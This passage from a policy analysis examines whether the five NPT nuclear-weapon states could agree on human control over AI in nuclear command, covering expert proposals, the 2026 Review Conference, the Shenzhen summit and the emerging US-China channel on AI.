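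Supporters of a human-control commitment answer that a declaration or an exchange of practice needs no inspection. Under the Mexican resolution, states would publish their policies and decide what to share. Su and colleagues propose going beyond the "human in the loop" to discuss how much human control each function requires and which uses of AI should be off limits. The five could discuss these questions without inspections. Lin himself favours self-imposed limits. He considers AI less risky where the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, there are clear standards for judging it and operators can isolate a failure. Officials could compare their practices against criteria like these.

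In such an exchange, a government that explains how its warning software works may help an adversary deceive it, so the most useful details are also the most sensitive. The other four would also have trouble telling an honest account from a false one, because they could not observe any event that would confirm it. The US-Russian agreement on missile launch notices, which survived the war in Ukraine, is easier to trust because each side can see whether a missile flies.

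Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear field than on other nuclear topics or other areas of AI. Concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation that traditional arms control lacks. The centre argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years, despite the concern that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. AI's commercial origins may also help, because some testing standards are already public and governments could refer to them without revealing classified programmes.

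This is the starting hypothesis of a new research project. The centre acknowledges that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is young, and that domestic politics can block an agreement. It is looking mainly for measures that Beijing and Washington might accept, while taking account of other nuclear powers' views. The Biden-Xi understanding suggests that rivals can agree on a narrow principle about AI, but the UN vote a year later suggests that broader commitments may not follow easily.

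### What experts from the five countries have proposed

Non-government experts have gone further than officials. The Normandy P5 Initiative, an unofficial or "track 2" dialogue, brought together experts from all five countries between 2022 and 2024. It advised the five governments to put AI on the official P5 agenda at working level, and its discussions also led to a framework for managing the risks. Officials at that level kept meeting during the war in Ukraine, so governments could follow the advice without first restoring contact between deputy foreign ministers. Sahil Shah has since proposed a dedicated working group on AI.

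Alice Saltini's study for the European Leadership Network, *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications: P5 Perspectives* (2023), examines how the five states view the use of AI in nuclear command and lays the basis for a method of assessing its risks. Research like this can expose differences in vocabulary, such as the Chinese and American meanings of "NC3", before they derail official talks.

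Agreement among such experts is evidence that people from all five countries can discuss AI in nuclear command and find proposals they can all accept. It is much weaker evidence of what their governments will do, because organisers tend to invite people who are willing to talk, and experts do not have to defend a compromise before a military command or a parliament. Some participants in track 2 talks have close official ties, so their presence may mean that a government tolerates the talks, but it does not mean that the government agrees to the proposals. Russia has not yet publicly made even the basic commitment to human control that the other four have made.

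## What the process was asked to do in 2025 and 2026, and what it did

Britain began its turn as chair of the P5 process in September 2025, giving the process's supporters a government to lobby. Thomas Countryman had published a plan for Britain's term six months earlier. Sahil Shah, a nuclear policy specialist at the Institute for Security and Technology, published his in April 2026, shortly before the Review Conference. Countryman hoped to restore the process to its former rank and speed it up. Shah asked for less than Countryman but put more emphasis on AI.

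### Two plans for the British chair

Countryman wanted nine or ten meetings a year, about as many as the five had held in three years of war. Between meetings, the ambassadors in Geneva and Vienna would have lunch or coffee together every month. Under his plan, no government would have a veto over the agenda, and officials would explain their positions to one another instead of spending the time on a communiqué. Britain would invite the deputy foreign ministers back towards the end of its term.

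AI in nuclear command was one of his 13 topics. He proposed extending the Biden-Xi understanding on human control to all five and putting it into practice, which in effect meant persuading Russia to accept it. He also wanted all five to carry out fail-safe reviews using a common procedure and publish the results. A common procedure would help rivals judge whether a review was thorough. Governments would probably publish only a summary, since a list of a nuclear command system's weak points would help anyone planning to attack it.

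Countryman expected that if London insisted on senior meetings, the others would eventually come. This is the weak point of the plan, because a government that cannot veto a topic can still send someone too junior to discuss it.

Shah, writing for the European Leadership Network, wanted the five to include technologists in their delegations and to take up AI over the next five-year review cycle, perhaps in a dedicated working group. They would develop a shared understanding of how AI changes a crisis, and then common minimum standards, including for human control. Any government can add technologists to its own delegation, but a working group needs the consent of all five. Minimum standards would require all five to accept the same text, and Shah himself warns that the forum cannot negotiate. He also reports that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new risk-reduction measures,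 although both had recently been willing to discuss specific types.

His ideas for improving the talks on doctrine need less agreement. He writes that those talks had remained largely a series of formal presentations. He suggests that each state instead describe how it understands another's doctrine and forces, and that the other state say what is right and wrong. Officials could do the same for AI. China might describe what it believes American warning software does with an ambiguous signal, and American officials could correct the description without revealing any code. The American officials could also lie, but they would still learn what Beijing fears.

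Shah also wanted better crisis communications. The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres operate around the clock and have never lost contact, but not every pair of the five countries has anything similar, and no link joins all five. Such a link would matter if warning software raised a false alarm, because the accused government could supply information that did not come from the same sensors. Its denial would not prove the alarm false, since a real attacker would also deny it, but the government could point to facts that the other side could check.

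### What the other governments were likely to accept

The United States asked the most of the P5 process and gave the least explanation. By early 2026 it was calling for strategic stability talks among all five states. At a congressional hearing on 25 March, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, was asked whether Washington had sought direct talks with Russia or China. He said only that it planned to engage through the P5 process, according to Countryman's chapter in *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026). Countryman found no sign of a specific American proposal for how such negotiations would work. China, France and Britain were all reluctant to join arms control talks until the two largest nuclear powers had cut their arsenals further.

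In the same collection, Emmanuelle Maitre of the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French research institute, writes that some of the five had called new measures impossible in current circumstances. She thinks the others should keep proposing them, because discussing them now may make them more likely to be adopted later. She also defends the secrecy of the process, arguing that officials will not talk openly about sensitive matters if they expect their discussions to be made public.

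Nikolai Sokov, a Russia specialist at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, says the Russian government likes existing arrangements and distrusts new ones. Moscow supports direct communication links and advance notice of missile launches but offers little beyond that. In its national report for the conference, Russia argued that a "mechanical enhancement of transparency" does not necessarily reduce strategic risks, and that careless transparency could increase them. That argument would apply especially to AI in warning systems, so Russia might accept a better hotline before it agreed to discuss how its software works.

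Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University argues that the P5 process "should never be held hostage by geopolitical factors". Jiang writes that AI complicates decisions and makes miscalculation more likely, and that China wants a more active role in controlling new military technologies. But Jiang places AI outside the scope of the NPT, links it to global governance, and does not propose a P5 working group. China's priority for the P5 is a treaty against using nuclear weapons first, and Jiang says China's disarmament ambassador has offered to discuss definitions and verification with the others. Jiang thinks such a treaty would simplify nuclear command and lower the risk of accidental use. If the treaty led states to give up launching on warning, they would also have less reason to rely on fast software. Other nuclear-weapon states, however, have long doubted China's existing no-first-use pledge.

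Maitre, Sokov and Shah are outside experts who cannot commit a government, but they independently describe much the same obstacle, which is that the five states would talk about risk but at least one would not adopt anything new.

### The British chairmanship and the Review Conference

Britain did not attempt the revival that Countryman had urged. Shah writes that Britain was cautious about widening the agenda or raising the rank of the participants because it was unwilling to return to normal relations with Russia. The two existing lines of work, on risk reduction and doctrine, continued. In March 2026 Countryman complained that neither Britain nor China, the previous chair, had shown enough ambition. His criticism accurately describes Britain's efforts, but a more ambitious chair would have faced the same resistance from Russia.

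The five traditionally issue a joint statement before a Review Conference, but Sokov thought one unlikely this time. Countryman suspected they could not even repeat the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence on nuclear war without each adding its own text. The Arms Control Association's December 2026 history of that sentence goes from the January 2022 statement to the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, with no restatement by the five in between.

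The conference opened in New York on 27 April and was due to end on 22 May. It closed without consensus on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). This was the third failure in a row. Before it opened, Maitre had considered a final document almost impossible because of disputes over the attacks on Iran, the Russian-occupied nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia and the lack of disarmament. Sokov had predicted that the nuclear-weapon states would split into a Western group and a Chinese-Russian one, rather than present a common front against their critics as they sometimes had in the past.

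One proposal made during the conference fits that prediction. On 1 May, France, Britain and the United States suggested that the five hold talks on ways to monitor nuclear tests, including very small ones. Like the 2022 working paper on human control, it set out what three allies wanted all five to do.

### The French agenda and the meeting in October

France announced its priorities for the P5 on the opening day of the Review Conference and has since become the group's chair. Its foreign minister said France would urge the five to discuss reducing strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material, bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, and strategic stability, with a view to a new security framework. AI is not on the list as the Arms Control Association quotes it. France could raise it under strategic risks, where the five already discuss miscalculation,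 but if it wanted a separate working group on AI, it would probably have named the subject.

The October meeting in New York took place alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The diplomats who disclosed it said it was meant to improve the participants' understanding of one another's nuclear doctrines and postures.

The United States and China were arguing about nuclear testing around the time of the meeting. The United States accuses China of carrying out a nuclear explosion with a force of 10 tons in June 2020, which would violate the 1996 test-ban treaty. On 24 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington had been quietly discussing the charge, and China's growing arsenal, with Beijing. On 6 October CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to nuclear laboratories. Three days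 later, Chinese officials denied making any such proposal.

In between, on 8 October, the American delegation held a public event at the UN on the treaty. Its announcement called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, repeated the accusation against China and an older, contested one against Russia. Several diplomats called the presentation confrontational. The dispute matters for AI because it takes up time and goodwill, which the forum has little of. A government that rejects a test ban as unverifiable, even though sensors can detect many explosions from far away, could also make the same objection to a promise about software.

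The table sets the main proposals against the public record.

| Proposal for the P5 | Proposed by | Public record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or ten meetings a year | Countryman | Arms Control Association still called the meetings infrequent in November 2026 |
| Meetings of deputy foreign ministers | Countryman | None announced |
| Human-control commitment by all five | Countryman | None announced |
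| Technologists in delegations; working group on AI | Shah | None announced |
| Common minimum standards for AI | Shah | None announced |
| Talks on strategic stability | United States | On France's agenda; no result announced |

"None announced" is stronger evidence in some rows than in others. The governments did not publicise the October meeting at all, so their silence about AI is almost no evidence that it went undiscussed there. A technologist could also have sat in one of the delegations without outsiders learning of it. But the five would have little reason to keep a shared commitment to human control secret, since its purpose would be partly to reassure other countries. The silence is therefore much better evidence that they have not agreed on AI than that they have not discussed it.

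### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was the first meeting of its kind. The three presidents issued a four-point joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Nuclear weapons are the last point, after UN reform, petroleum products and criticism of the International Criminal Court.

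The nuclear point is two sentences long. In one, the presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the other, they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the dialogue, name no officials to lead it, and do not mention AI. The promise of a dialogue is their only addition to the statement the five leaders signed in January 2022. They leave out much of that statement, including its assurance that the five states do not target one another and its restatement of their duty to pursue disarmament.

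The day before, Isabelle Williams had set out what a useful meeting might produce, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026). She hoped all three countries would commit to human control over nuclear use, open a senior channel on AI and nuclear risk, and conduct regular fail-safe reviews. She also wanted China and the United States to improve their crisis communications and discuss notifying each other of missile tests, as each already does with Russia. The declaration contains none of these. It comes closest to her final proposal, a shared commitment to American talks with Russia and with China on strategic stability, including the risks from AI. Williams had advised modest expectations and said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start such talks, would be significant. The leaders made the commitment in Shenzhen but did not issue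 the directives.

Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three would stay in contact at working level. The one hint of movement was that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had answered his appeals for restraint by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so China may have kept the condition without mentioning it.

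### What a forum without Britain and France gains and loses

The three-way format has some advantages. It involves presidents directly, and a president can order a reluctant military to discuss its warning systems. Only three governments can block a text, instead of five. The format also commits China to a nuclear dialogue with Washington outside the P5, after three years without formal talks.

Leaving out Britain and France would also create serious gaps. Russia watches their nuclear forces closely and wants them counted in any future agreement. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron announced plans to enlarge the French arsenal and extend its protective role in Europe. A mistaken warning could arise between Russia and either country, and a rule agreed in Shenzhen would not bind Britain or France. Their absence would also leave the United States as the only government taking part that had ever endorsed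 the wider promise of human control, which covers the information behind a nuclear decision, and it is no longer clear that Washington would defend that promise.

The three-way talks also have no formal tie to the NPT. The three presidents have not offered non-nuclear states even the briefings that the five give on request. A smaller group is unlikely to satisfy countries that already see the five as a cartel.

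### The American-Chinese channel on AI

China and the United States have gone further on AI by themselves. In September 2026, members of an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, and that one government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports. This would be harder to handle than an ordinary false alarm, because the intrusion would be real and the only doubt would be about who caused it and why. A fast way to ask the other side about it would be valuable.

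Later that month Xi visited the White House. American officials had already announced plans for an incident line on AI, but the visit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) is more positive about the outcome. Both accounts can be true if the leaders agreed to create a channel but signed nothing about how it would work. In China's summary, which was even less specific, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

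The two militaries also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but does not mention AI. This was the group's fourth meeting, so the two sides at least have a working forum where officers could raise AI.

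Trump and Xi then held their own meeting in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to renewing the promise that Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, and it suggests that Washington will accept a principle it cannot verify. It is broader than the 2024 promise in one way, because it covers conventional weapons. But Bessent first said it applied to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" actions and operations. Both versions would cover a nuclear launch, but they might not cover a computer's assessment that an attack was under way.

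The agreement is known from Bessent's description, not from a joint text, and either side could easily reinterpret a spoken understanding. On the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These positions leave room for a bilateral rule, but less room for one that Washington would help spread to other countries.

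Such a rule might still reach the P5 in the way Countryman proposed in 2025, with two rivals agreeing on a principle and the other three then adopting it. Britain and France would have little difficulty, because they have already promised more. Russia remains the obstacle. Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the day the two reportedly agreed on human involvement, but Bessent did not include him in the agreement, and the declaration that all three signed does not mention the subject. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
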